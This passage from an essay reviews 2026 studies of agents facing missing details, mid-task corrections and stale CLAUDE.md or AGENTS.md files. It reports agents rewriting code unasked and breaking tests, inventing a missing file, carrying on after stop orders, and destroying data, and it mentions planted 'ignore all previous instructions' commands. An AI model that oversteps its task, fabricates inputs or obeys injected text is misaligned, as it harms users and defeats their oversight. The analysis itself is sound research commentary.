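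The samples are small. On MCP-Atlas, the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 for goals means 9 successful pairs out of 18 instead of 14, and with four models, those 18 pairs could come from as few as five tasks. The reported counts are also inconsistent. Those for TheAgentCompany total 130, although 30 tasks and three models make only 90 pairs, and those for SWE-Bench Pro total 88, although there should be at most 54. Tasks with two missing details may appear twice, but according to the paper, each pair was counted only once.

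Gulati and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit only for answers that came by 30% of the run, and only for goals and constraints whose absence made the agent fail. A less noisy measure is the number of actions the agent took before the answer arrived that a fully informed agent did not take. On SWE-Bench Pro, this number rose from 0.7 for answers at 10% of the run to 10.4 for answers at 90%. Some of those actions were useful exploration, such as looking through a database to find the right table, so fewer were actually wasted.

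### Is a late answer worse than none?

Of the 22 results for answers given at 70% or 90% of the run, counting the constraints that the table leaves out, 12 were better than the result with no answer, four were the same and six were worse. These results do not support the claim in Gulati and colleagues' abstract that delaying any kind of clarification past the middle of a run leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked.

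Inputs on MCP-Atlas come closest to supporting the claim, with 0.32 and 0.25 against 0.33, but these differences are only one percentage point and about two pairs out of 28. Of the other four shortfalls, two are one point each for goals on MCP-Atlas, one is four points for goals on TheAgentCompany, and one is a single pair out of five for context. In the body of the paper, Gulati and colleagues conclude that neither benchmark supports the claim that late constraints do more harm than good.

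Late information can still do harm sometimes. In one task, the agent had to write a budget report and didn't know that all figures should be in thousands. Agents that learned this halfway through tried to convert what they had written and sometimes introduced rounding errors, which lowered their partial scores below those of agents that never knew. A specifier who remembers something late should still mention it, then ask the agent to recheck the whole result.

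### When the models chose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which the agents could ask the user questions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each had 100 sessions on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany, all with missing information. The agents were warned that critical information might be missing and told to ask the user for it.

GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, despite the warning. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded less often, in 3% of its sessions compared with 11%. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number, but the two models differ in many other ways that could also explain the result.

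Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time, but this goes further than their evidence. The advice to settle goals within the first 10% comes from MCP-Atlas, while these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where learning the goal made no reliable difference at any point. GPT-5.2's average of 43% is also inside the window that the paper recommends for inputs. The percentages for questions and inserted answers are not comparable either, because the first are based on the length of the actual session and the second on the length of a fully informed run. The paper also calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which is odd because the model asked in only about half of the sessions, even though every task lacked something.

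### Adding time to the value of a question

Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method, in which a model asks a question only when it is worth more than the penalty for asking, adapts well to the stakes. In one comparison, each question deducted 0.05 points, a correct guess of an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. In the animal game, the model stopped after eight questions with the right answer, although it was only 55% confident. Under a rule that required 90% confidence, it took 17 questions. In the medical case, the model stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis under the 90% rule, but asked 13 under the value-of-information method and got the diagnosis right.

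The method did worse when the penalty for each question was high, because it still asked too many. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash that deducted 0.20 points per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0.

In all of these tests the agent asks its questions first and then takes one final action, so a question never loses value while the agent works. A rough way to include time is to compare asking now with asking after the next stretch of work. Let $V$ be the value of an answer now, $c$ the cost of asking, $C$ the share of the task that the next stretch would commit, and $p$ the chance that the agent finds the answer by itself during that stretch. Asking now yields $V-c$. Waiting, and then asking only if necessary, yields $(1-C)V-(1-p)c$. Waiting is better when

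$$p\,c>C\,V$$

In the earlier example of a request with two readings, an answer was worth 45 points. Suppose asking a question deducts 10 points and the agent has an even chance of finding the answer itself. Waiting to ask then saves 5 points on average, so it makes sense only if the next stretch of work commits less than about 11% of the task. Reading files commits nothing, so the agent should do that before it asks, but it should not start sending invitations until it has asked.

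The agent can do other work while it waits for a reply. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search old records for the missing detail, ask a person who is available only part of the time, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with nothing else to do may do best to search first and ask only if the search fails. They prove that an otherwise identical agent with other work left may do best to ask at once. Searching would take time from that work, but the agent can keep working while a person answers.

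The advantage can be tiny. In one of their examples, asking at once lowers the average total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The total includes a cost for the person's time, and if that cost is set even slightly too low, the advantage disappears.

Wang and colleagues show that when several agents share one person, no score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. Suppose one agent has an urgent question whose answer is probably in the records, and another has a less urgent question whose answer probably isn't. The person should answer the urgent one first. But if a third agent arrives with a question only the person can answer, it may be better to answer the less urgent question first and let the agent with the urgent one search the records. That agent will probably find its answer, which frees the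 person to help the third.

### Whether a good conversation at the start is enough

The MCP-Atlas results for goals might suggest that the specifier should discuss the task at the start and then leave. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on 100 programming tasks based on real Upwork freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. In one arrangement, an agent first questioned a simulated client for as long as it chose, then wrote the program without further contact. In a second, it could switch between asking and coding throughout.

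| Model | No conversation | Questions only before coding | Questions at any time | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Each figure is the share of tasks on which the program passed every test. Both models did much worse when the client stayed available during coding. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up their earlier assumptions with the newer answers. The agents also answered questions about the requirements less accurately.

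This is the best evidence against keeping a channel open, but it only shows how these two models used it. They could have asked everything first in the second arrangement too. They are also the cheapest of the nine models in the study, and a stronger one might keep better track of what had changed. Li and colleagues did not test the most sensible combination, a thorough conversation at the start and a channel that the agent uses later only for surprises.

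The opening conversation also missed many requirements. With complete requirements, the two models passed another 26% and 32% of the tasks. Across all nine models, the agents stopped asking when the client had fully disclosed, on average, only 34–54% of the hidden requirements. In the real conversations behind the tasks, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came up later.

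More patient questioning at the start would uncover some of these. It would miss gaps that surface only during the work, as many did in the test by Trinh and colleagues, and requirements that the specifier doesn't know about. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a feature that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so the retry would charge customers twice. An agent could learn this from the logs but not by asking the owner "anything else?"

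Liu and colleagues analysed 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have worked out 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself, and presumably needed the person for the rest. In tests built around such omissions, eight leading models solved 53 to 67 percentage points fewer tasks than with a full specification. Agents that overlooked the evidence in the project did not make up the difference, even with feedback from a simulated user over as many as four submissions.

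Questions at the start may also make people less alert to errors. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment with 180 participants, people noticed the error in 50% of the answers that contained one when the model had asked no clarifying questions, but in only 40% when it had. Perhaps they trusted an answer more because they had helped to shape it. If the same happens with longer tasks, a specifier should take particular care to check the result after a careful briefing.

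In all these experiments the right answer stayed the same throughout. Gulati and colleagues measured the harm from learning it late, and Li and colleagues deliberately kept each client's requirements fixed, so neither study covers a stale goal. If a specifier's goal changes once every 100 hours on average, as in an earlier example, it will change during about 8% of eight-hour tasks, no matter how thorough the conversation at the start was.

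## Agents whose users change the request midway

When a request no longer matches what the user wants, the user often knows before the agent does and has to tell it, rather than wait for it to notice a gap and ask. By then, the agent may already have acted on the old request. Several recent benchmarks send the agent a correction mid-task and check whether the finished work fits the new request.

### A message 60% of the way through

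Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested six models on InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites, including a forum, a shop and a map. They had a language model split each task into an opening request and a later message, and then checked the messages by hand. There are three kinds of message:

- An addition supplies something new. In the paper's example, the user wants to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then adds that the trip starts at Randyland, an attraction in Pittsburgh.
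- A revision corrects a mistake, as when someone asks for March's sales and then says they meant April's.
- A retraction drops a condition, as when someone looks for a jacket under $50 and then says the price doesn't matter.

The agent first carried out the opening request to the end. Zou and colleagues then replayed the same actions, inserted the message at a set point (by default 60% of the way through) and let the agent continue from there. They measured success as

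$$SR(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\tau_i\leq k]$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\tau_i$ is the number of actions the agent took after the message before it completed task $i$. $SR(10)$ is therefore the share of tasks that the agent completed within ten actions of the message.

When users added to their request, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 50% of the time within ten actions and 55% within 30. If it hadn't succeeded after ten actions, it had only about a 10% chance of succeeding in the next 20. The other models' success rates levelled off at about the same point. On short tasks like these, the person who set the task can therefore find out quite soon whether a correction has worked.

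The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded without and with the message, calculated from the paper's counts. In both columns, success means meeting the final request.

| Model | Addition: without | with | Revision: without | with | Retraction: without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 2% | 54% | 30% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 4% | 41% | 26% | 39% |
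| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 5% | 37% | 18% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 2% | 26% | 16% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 1% | 26% | 20% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 2% | 18% | 13% | 19% |

Revisions mattered most, because an agent working from a wrong date almost never gets the right answer. Retractions mattered least, because an agent that obeys an unnecessary condition may still find the right jacket, though it may take longer. Opus 4.5 averaged about 12 actions when it received the retraction and 20 when it didn't.

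Additions hardly changed the number of actions, but they made the models write more. The average increase ranged from 38 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) for Qwen3 to 1,699 tokens (44%) for Haiku 4.5. Much of Haiku's extra text came from tasks that it failed with or without the addition.

Adding to the request turned success into failure in only one to five tasks per model. Retracting part of it did so in five to ten, which is surprising because a retraction makes the request less demanding. For Mistral Large 3, retractions turned 21 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model can act differently when it continues from the same point twice.

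Zou and colleagues also split the information into three messages that mixed the different kinds. Opus 4.5 completed 21% of the tasks after one message, 36% after two and 42% after all three. Success was bound to rise because each message supplied something the agent needed. But Opus 4.5's final figure was at least nine percentage points below its results when the changes came in a single message, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did about as well either way. DeepSeek V3.1 did slightly worse after the third message than after the second.

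Opus 4.5 did better with later messages, succeeding on 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came 80% of the way through. Zou and colleagues report the opposite pattern for weaker models, but their table lists the same figures for Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 at three of the four positions, so at least one model's figures must be wrong.

The result for Opus 4.5 differs sharply from the steep decline that Gulati and colleagues found for missing goals on MCP-Atlas. This is probably because of the main limitation of the benchmark used to test Opus 4.5. Its messages were designed not to invalidate progress the agent had already made, so the agent rarely had to undo anything. Even so, agents sometimes left old work in place. In a failed version of the Randyland task, the agent may acknowledge the new starting point but leave the old one in the map's "From" field,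 and then report the travel times for the wrong trip.

### Messages that reach a model while it is thinking

Current models often reason at length before they act, and a correction may arrive while they are still reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, changed a condition in mathematics problems or left details out of programming problems, then supplied the correct information 10 to 90% of the way through the model's reasoning. In one problem, contest judges give scores from 0 to some maximum, and the update corrects the minimum to 1.

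Accuracy fell by as much as 60% when the update came late. At the 30% point, roughly 80% of the errors came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model doubts the update and continues with the original problem, even though the instructions had warned it to expect updates.

The researchers inserted a sentence after the update, written as if the model had thought it, stating that the model had verified that the update came from the user. This largely eliminated the losses on two sets of easier mathematics problems, but they persisted on competition mathematics and in programming. Continuing after the update also usually took less reasoning than starting again.

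An agent that accepts every message labelled as a correction, without verifying who sent it, would also accept one that a stranger planted on a web page. It is safer for the surrounding software to check who sent each message and pass that information to the model in a form that nobody else can imitate.

The 60% figure probably overstates the problem for current agents. Wu and colleagues mainly tested open-weight models from 2025, and they put the update inside the model's own reasoning because not every model could accept a new message at that point. Models did better when the update came as an ordinary user message than when it appeared in their reasoning without the reassuring sentence.

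When told to answer faster, some models stopped reasoning almost at once, and their accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%. A user who is short of time may do better to ask for a smaller result instead.

A slow agent may read a correction too late to use it. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, an agent uses the apps on a simulated phone while time passes and messages arrive. In one task, it has to update the calendar if a friend suggests a different time to view a property. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 40% on tasks that required adapting to such events, compared with 69% on tasks that only required a long series of actions. It scored 0% on tasks with deadlines, but 34% on them when the simulation didn't count its thinking time. Stronger models have replaced GPT-5, so the scores are out of date, but any agent that reads its messages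 only between long periods of reasoning will have this problem to some degree.

### New requests that push out old ones

An agent can apply a correction and forget the rest of the job. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave five commercial voice agents five requests at once, such as checks before a journey. While the agents worked, a simulated user changed the order of priority, withdrew a request or added a sixth.

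When the user changed nothing, the agents obtained and reported every result in 80% of conversations on average. This fell to 74% after a withdrawal, 68% after a change of priority and 59% after an addition. An addition meant delivering six results instead of five, which alone would lower the average only to about 76% if each result were equally likely to go missing. Three of the agents reported the added result every time but delivered all six in only 50 to 75% of conversations.

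When users withdrew a request, one agent, GPT Live 1.0, still reported the unwanted result in 60% of cases. That wastes a few seconds of a listener's time, but an agent booking hotels could spend money on a withdrawn request.

When the user interrupted a spoken report with a question, all five agents answered it, but on average they returned to the unfinished report only 49% of the time, compared with 74% after a simple request to pause. A person who asks for a detail may therefore never hear the rest of the report, and has no obvious sign that anything is missing.

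Programming agents have similar trouble over longer jobs. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks, presenting each task in three ways. The models completed 40% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at the start, 52% when the requirements came in stages, and 64% when a simulated user also reported what didn't work, at most twice per stage.

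This seems to contradict the study by Li and colleagues, in which agents did better if they asked all their questions before coding. But the agents in that study managed the conversation themselves, while the user in Feng and colleagues' study decided what to raise and when. Each new request also gave the agent another full session to work, so some of the gain probably came from extra effort. The user's reports of failures were based on acceptance tests, so they were more accurate than most people's would be.

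The corrections took a lot of attention for what they achieved. Across all the models, the simulated user sent about 19 corrections for each additional task completed. The figure was about 11 for Grok 4.6 and about 61 for GPT-6 Astra, which already did well without corrections, though the Astra figure is based on a difference of only two tasks. Of the stages that failed at first, only 15% were fully correct after two corrections. Agents also broke things that had worked, and 11% of the requirements that had passed failed a later check.

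### When earlier work has to change

InterruptBench can't show how much the change itself reduces success, because the agents in its comparison runs never received the message and so worked toward the wrong result. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more useful comparison by saving a programming agent's work partway through a task and continuing from there twice, once with no change and once with a change that affected the task. They judged each continuation by the conditions that applied to it.

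All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67% to 25%, Claude Fable 5.1's from 62% to 18% and Claude Opus 5's from 54% to 16%. The strongest systems also did worse when the change came later. GPT-6 Astra's score for completing both continuations was 20 percentage points lower when the change came in the last third of the schedule than in the first.

These figures don't measure how well agents follow a clear correction. Only three of the 12 kinds of change were new requirements, corrective feedback or revised goals. The others included tools that stopped working as before and edits by colleagues, and the agent could discover some changes only by checking for them. The scoring was also very strict, so an agent that produced working code could still fail for not checking the current state before editing.

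Still, some of the failures were serious. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed the original fault and passed all 39 of the original tests, but deleted a function that a colleague had added in the meantime. In two other tasks, the user cancelled the request after an operation outside the code had already taken effect. The agent reversed the operation both times, but the code still failed its checks. Undoing a cancelled task requires finding everything the task changed, and the agent had reversed only the most obvious part.

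Dialogue from before the change seems to be part of the problem. In a separate test with five systems, Huang and colleagues announced the change, gave the agent a fresh view of the current state, and then removed the old dialogue. Together, these steps raised scores by 6 to 9 percentage points, but only to 11 to 18%. Removing the old dialogue helped most in four of the five systems. Allowing more than four million tokens after the change made almost no difference, so the token limit alone doesn't explain the low scores.

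An agent can also trust the user too much. In *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user edited the code while the agent was working. The edits looked plausible but conflicted with the task. Success fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models, but only by 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 for GPT-5.5. In 63% of the failed runs, the user's faulty code remained at the end. Strong models can evidently disregard a mistaken edit when the original goal still stands. Telling a mistake from a change of mind is harder, and when the two would lead to different results, the agent should ask the user which it is.

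### What an unreliable correction is worth

A correction is worth sending if the tasks it rescues, minus those it spoils, justify the effort. If a finished task is worth $V$, and the message rescues a share $g$ of tasks and spoils a share $h$, its net value is

$$(g-h)\,V-c$$

where $c$ is the cost of writing the message and checking what the agent did with it. Suppose a task is worth \$100. On the InterruptBench counts, a revision sent to Claude Opus 4.5 is worth about \$52 before that cost, while a retraction sent to Mistral Large 3 is worth about \$7. If the message and the check take \$10 of someone's time, the first is a bargain and the second a waste.

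The specifier needs to check that a correction worked, because Opus 4.5 failed 46% of the time even after a revision. A specifier who assumes the correction worked may be worse off than one who knows the result is out of date. The agent can make checking quicker by restating the current request in full, including the parts that haven't changed, and listing the earlier work it needs to redo. This would reveal a forgotten request or an outdated starting point before the agent built on it.

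Repeating a correction that hasn't worked is often a poor use of time. In Feng and colleagues' study, two corrections repaired only 15% of the stages, which implies that each had about an 8% chance of success if the chances were independent. The agent had already failed on these stages, so they were harder than average, but the specifier should still consider starting again after one or two failed corrections.

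Restarting makes sense if the better chance of success is worth more than the cost of repeating the work. If a corrected run has a 54% chance of success and a fresh run with the right request would have 65%, restarting a \$100 task is worth it when repeating the work costs less than \$11. A dozen clicks on a website would probably meet that limit, but two days of programming probably wouldn't. For longer jobs, a sensible compromise is to keep the files but start a new conversation with the current request and an up-to-date account of the work, as Huang and colleagues' results suggest.

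None of this is good enough for an order to stop. People have sent such orders to agents that carried on regardless, so the software around the model should enforce them. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the chip company NVIDIA that does part of this. When the user revises a task, the system withdraws the old version's permission to publish output before letting the new version reuse whatever is still valid. In a replay of recorded interruptions of coding agents, the system let no obsolete output through. The protection doesn't depend on whether the model accepts or retains the correction, but it can't take back an email that the agent has already sent.

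## Agents that follow instructions the facts have overtaken

Often nobody sends a correction, because the specifier hasn't noticed the change or doesn't realise that the agent still relies on the old version. The agent may come across signs of the change itself, in the files it reads or in a passing remark. It can then act on those signs, ask about them, or carry on as before.

Programming agents face this choice because of *instruction files*, which describe how a project is built and the conventions its code follows. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and OpenAI's Codex CLI reads one called AGENTS.md. As with the customers' tests at Chrysler, people use these files to answer a question once for all later tasks. But unlike a test, which usually fails when it no longer fits the code, a sentence in a text file can become outdated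 without any warning.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories (stores of a project's code) in which teams had never modified 73.8% of instruction files after adding them. An unchanged file can still be correct, but a check of 356 public repositories found that 23% had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. For 24 days, Codex CLI's own repository contained an instruction for agents to update a document that had already been deleted.

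### A file that no longer matches the code

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code consistently used another. For example, the file might tell agents to report progress with "print", which writes text to the screen, while every module used "logging", which labels messages by severity and can store them. The 16 kinds of conflict also included how to represent money and how to signal an error. For each kind, the file and the code swapped conventions in some projects, so a model's general preference for logging, for instance, could not explain the results. Each project came with a request for a new feature that required four or five choices between conventions but mentioned none of them.

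Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each did every project four times unattended, for a total of 320 runs. Two of the four runs were as described. For the other two, the user's own instruction file also included a one-sentence instruction to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagreed, and to list the disagreements in the final reply.

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the stale file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code.

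| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict at the end | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

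Claude Code reported the conflict in all but one of its runs without the sentence, but it followed the file anyway. In one reply it listed four modules that "still use logging" and other conventions, "which go against CLAUDE.md". This describes the up-to-date code as the part that needs fixing, and a specifier who trusted the report might ask the agent to change those modules to match the file.

Without anyone asking, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, it replaced a named set of columns with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer load the set. All 20 rewrites came from 24 attempts at 12 projects. Codex CLI never rewrote the code in the other 28 projects, so something about particular projects probably triggered the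 rewrites.

An earlier study, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), gave agents a written standard that contradicted working code in the same project. The agents followed the standard on every contested decision in all 39 trials, even when it required worse code, such as dividing money in a way that can introduce rounding errors.

In a further test, agents wrote the better form of code 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% of the time with no standard and only the existing code as a guide, and never with an outdated standard. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a team is better off deleting an outdated file than leaving it in place.

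### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu attribute this to the different ways agents receive the file and the code. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message, after a statement that the model must follow these instructions exactly. The code arrives as tool output when the agent opens a project file. Developers train models to rank instructions from the user and the system above anything a tool returns, an ordering known as the *instruction hierarchy*.

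This ordering protects against planted commands. A web page or a downloaded file may contain one, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and an agent that obeyed it could leak data or delete files. But the same training gives a stale line in an instruction file priority over the code it once described. Xu and Wu point out that such a line is often worded as a command although it was really a description. For example, "Use print() for progress messages" records what the code did when someone wrote the line.

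The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The extra sentence was an instruction about this kind of conflict, so an obedient agent would have followed it regardless of why it had preferred the file before. A more direct test would put the stale rule in an ordinary document that the agent opens with a tool. If agents still preferred the rule to the code, the way they received the rule could not fully explain the preference.

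The 33% in Mohammadi and colleagues' test also suggests another cause. The agents often failed to copy a good convention from the code even when no file contradicted it, so they may give little weight to examples, which show what somebody did earlier but, unlike a written rule, don't state what to do next.

### When the code is the wrong guide

In every project that Xu and Wu built, the file was the outdated source. A rule that always favours the code was therefore bound to do well if the agents obeyed it, and the 91.4% says nothing about how often the rule would be right in ordinary work. There are at least three situations in which it would be wrong:

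- A team has decided to move from print to logging and has updated the file first. An agent that follows the existing code will keep adding to what the team is trying to remove.
- The code contains a mistake that the file was meant to prevent. In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, the standard required money in whole cents and the code used less exact division.
- The line is a real rule, such as a ban on storing passwords in the code, and earlier programmers broke it.

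Xu and Wu recognise part of this problem. They contrast "Run the tests before you commit", which an agent should obey, with "We use print for progress messages", which it can check against the code. But their sentence leaves the agent to work out which kind of line it is reading. Their sentence also gives more authority to text that arrives through tools. This applies only to coding conventions, but someone who could add code to a project might use it to spread an unsafe convention.

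The agent often can't tell from the file and the code which of them is current. If the file requires logging but the project is full of print statements, the file might be obsolete, or the team might have just begun switching to logging. The version history could help, because it shows when somebody last edited that line of the file and when the code changed. If the history doesn't show which is current, the agent has to ask or guess.

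Suppose the file is the outdated source with probability $p$. Wrongly following the code would do damage $L_c$, and wrongly following the file would do damage $L_f$. The agent's best guess then has an expected loss of

$$\min\{(1-p)\,L_c,\;\;p\,L_f\}$$

and the agent should ask if a question costs less than that. If $p$ is 0.9 and either mistake would cost \$50 to repair, following the code loses \$5 on average, so a \$20 question isn't worth asking. Xu and Wu's sentence works well here.

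Now suppose the conflict is about money, and wrongly following the code would produce \$2,000 of incorrect invoices. Following the code then has an expected loss of \$200, and following the file only \$45, even though the file is probably out of date. Asking the \$20 question is better than either. A fixed order of precedence can't account for this, because it depends only on where a statement came from and not on how much damage a mistake would do.

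### Changes that agents could find but do not look for

In those projects, the evidence of a change was in files that the agent had to read anyway. In other tasks, the agent has to suspect a change before it will find any evidence. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested this by requesting recommendations from agents that could search the web. In one request, a user compiling a book on programming languages wants veteran British computer scientists to write a foreword. Tony Hoare would be an obvious choice, but he died in March 2026, after the models had finished their training.

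When the researchers asked directly whether such a person was alive, nearly all the agents answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time at high reasoning effort. When the request didn't raise the question, accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 percentage points with the models' own search tools. In 13 of the 15 setups where the researchers could examine the searches, at least three-quarters of the failures involving deaths came from agents that never ran a search that could have revealed the death.

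Agents did better when the person had left a public office, with a median drop of 15 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest that the models are more likely to check in these cases because officeholders change routinely. A death is much less likely in any given month, but it also rules out the recommendation.

The test exaggerates how often ordinary requests go wrong, because it kept only requests for which a model without web access named the person in all three attempts. With a shared search tool, GPT-5.4's accuracy on deaths rose from 35.5% at low reasoning effort to 94.5% at high effort, mainly because it searched more often. For facts that are on the web, a more careful agent could therefore solve much of the problem without contacting anyone.

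However, checking everything would take a lot of work. The agent would first have to list the assumptions its recommendation leaves unstated, such as that the person is alive, and then check each one for every candidate. Phukan and colleagues propose that agents prioritize assumptions that are likely to be outdated and that heavily affect the answer. They also describe a case that this would miss. Someone wants to go on safari next month, but a drought has driven the animals away from a popular reserve. The agent confirms that the reserve is open and recommends it, because it didn't consider the weather.

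### Preferences that change without a statement

An agent can't find out from a web search what the person who set its task now wants. People often mention an event that would change their wishes but don't spell out its consequences. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later asks how to recover from a broken leg, without ever saying that they have stopped cycling.

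The researchers tested each change in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held, requested help that depended on the new situation, and made a request as if the old fact were still true, such as asking for a maintenance plan for a bicycle that the user rides every day. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model tested, though stronger ones have since appeared. When both remarks were about the same fact, such as where the user lived, it succeeded on 92% of the direct questions, 71% of the requests that depended on the new situation and 30% of those based on the old fact. When it had to infer the change from a different fact, as with the broken leg, the figures fell to 69%, 55% and 14%.

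Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one scenario, a user who had said they were used to life in Portland mentions relentless dry heat and finding a bark scorpion in a boot. The agent is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but they might be on holiday. A sensible assistant would ask where they are before recommending a local dentist.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on histories of six months of conversation with a simulated user. One user likes to explore ideas through Socratic questions, but starts to prefer direct advice after becoming a chief executive and doesn't mention the change in preference. The models had to choose from five options the reply that best suited the user's current preferences. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time.

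Outdated preferences explain only a small part of these errors. When the old preference was among the options, models chose it in 29.2% of their wrong answers on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. They did only 2.7 percentage points worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The benchmark is hard mostly for other reasons, including a filter that removed every question any of five models could answer without the history.

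A smaller test with newer models is more useful for judging what a channel to the specifier could add. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations for 200 questions, and the models scored 27% and 58% respectively. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 percentage points, though Astra still failed about half the time. The models evidently had trouble inferring the new preference even from the relevant conversations alone, and a brief message from the specifier partly solved this.

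Better inference wouldn't always be enough. Three people read the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, then tried to pick the new preference from five options. Their majority choice matched the intended answer on 86.7% of 60 questions, so the event did not always make the new preference clear, even to people who were shown the relevant messages.

Most events don't change what people want. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks, asking them to rate six preferences before and after an experience they had planned. Only 17.5% of 470 such events changed preferences substantially, so an agent that always assumed such a change would usually be wrong. The researchers counted a change as substantial if two to five of the six ratings shifted by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

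An event can be a good reason to ask even if it probably hasn't changed the preference the agent is about to act on. If there is a 17.5% chance that it has, and a question costs \$20, asking is worthwhile when acting on the outdated preference would waste more than about \$114. The agent could skip the question before choosing a restaurant, but should probably ask before booking a two-week cycling holiday for someone who has just mentioned an injury.

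### Who has to start the contact

An agent won't ask about a change if it doesn't recognise the signs, or if it notices a conflict but takes the instruction as decisive and so doesn't consider itself stuck. Some of Mohammadi and colleagues' agents did stop when a necessary fact was missing. Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did, and Claude Haiku invented the missing file in three of eight. A stale instruction is harder to catch than a missing fact because the agent already has a plausible answer.

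Xu and Wu's agents worked unattended, so the experiment can't show whether they would have asked someone who was available. But a person who sets a task and relies on the agent to report a problem is taking a considerable risk. Either that person has to contact the agent, or the check-ins have to be scheduled.

If the agent asks only whether the goal still stands, a specifier who has forgotten what is in the instruction file may say yes. A more useful check names the assumption the agent is relying on and the evidence against it, such as "CLAUDE.md says print, but all six modules use logging." When the specifier questions the agent, an open question is safer than one that assumes the old situation still holds, because Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom rejected a false premise.

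Claude Code's final reports were much more useful than Codex CLI's silence, since a team could use them to correct the file. But they came after the work was finished, too late to consult the specifier, who could only accept the agent's choice or have it redone. Redoing a few print statements may take minutes, but it would be too late to change an email already sent or a payment already made. An agent could instead read the relevant files, collect the conflicts and send them in one message before it edits anything. A version of Xu and Wu's sentence could require this whenever someone is available, with the existing code as the default if nobody replies, although they did not test one.

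An agent that considers only its own task will also ask too seldom about a stale file. Suppose that following the file adds \$5 of work per task and asking a question costs \$20. For a single task, the agent should carry on. But every later session reads the same file, so if at least five tasks will use it before anyone corrects it, a question that leads to a correction saves more than it costs. The agent can't easily know how many tasks will follow, but the team can, so the team could tell agents to raise such conflicts the first time they find them.

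## Two incidents: a deleted inbox and a deleted database

Nobody was there to object when Xu and Wu's agents followed an outdated file. In two widely reported incidents, an agent destroyed data even though the user had given it a clear instruction and was in close contact with it.

### The inbox

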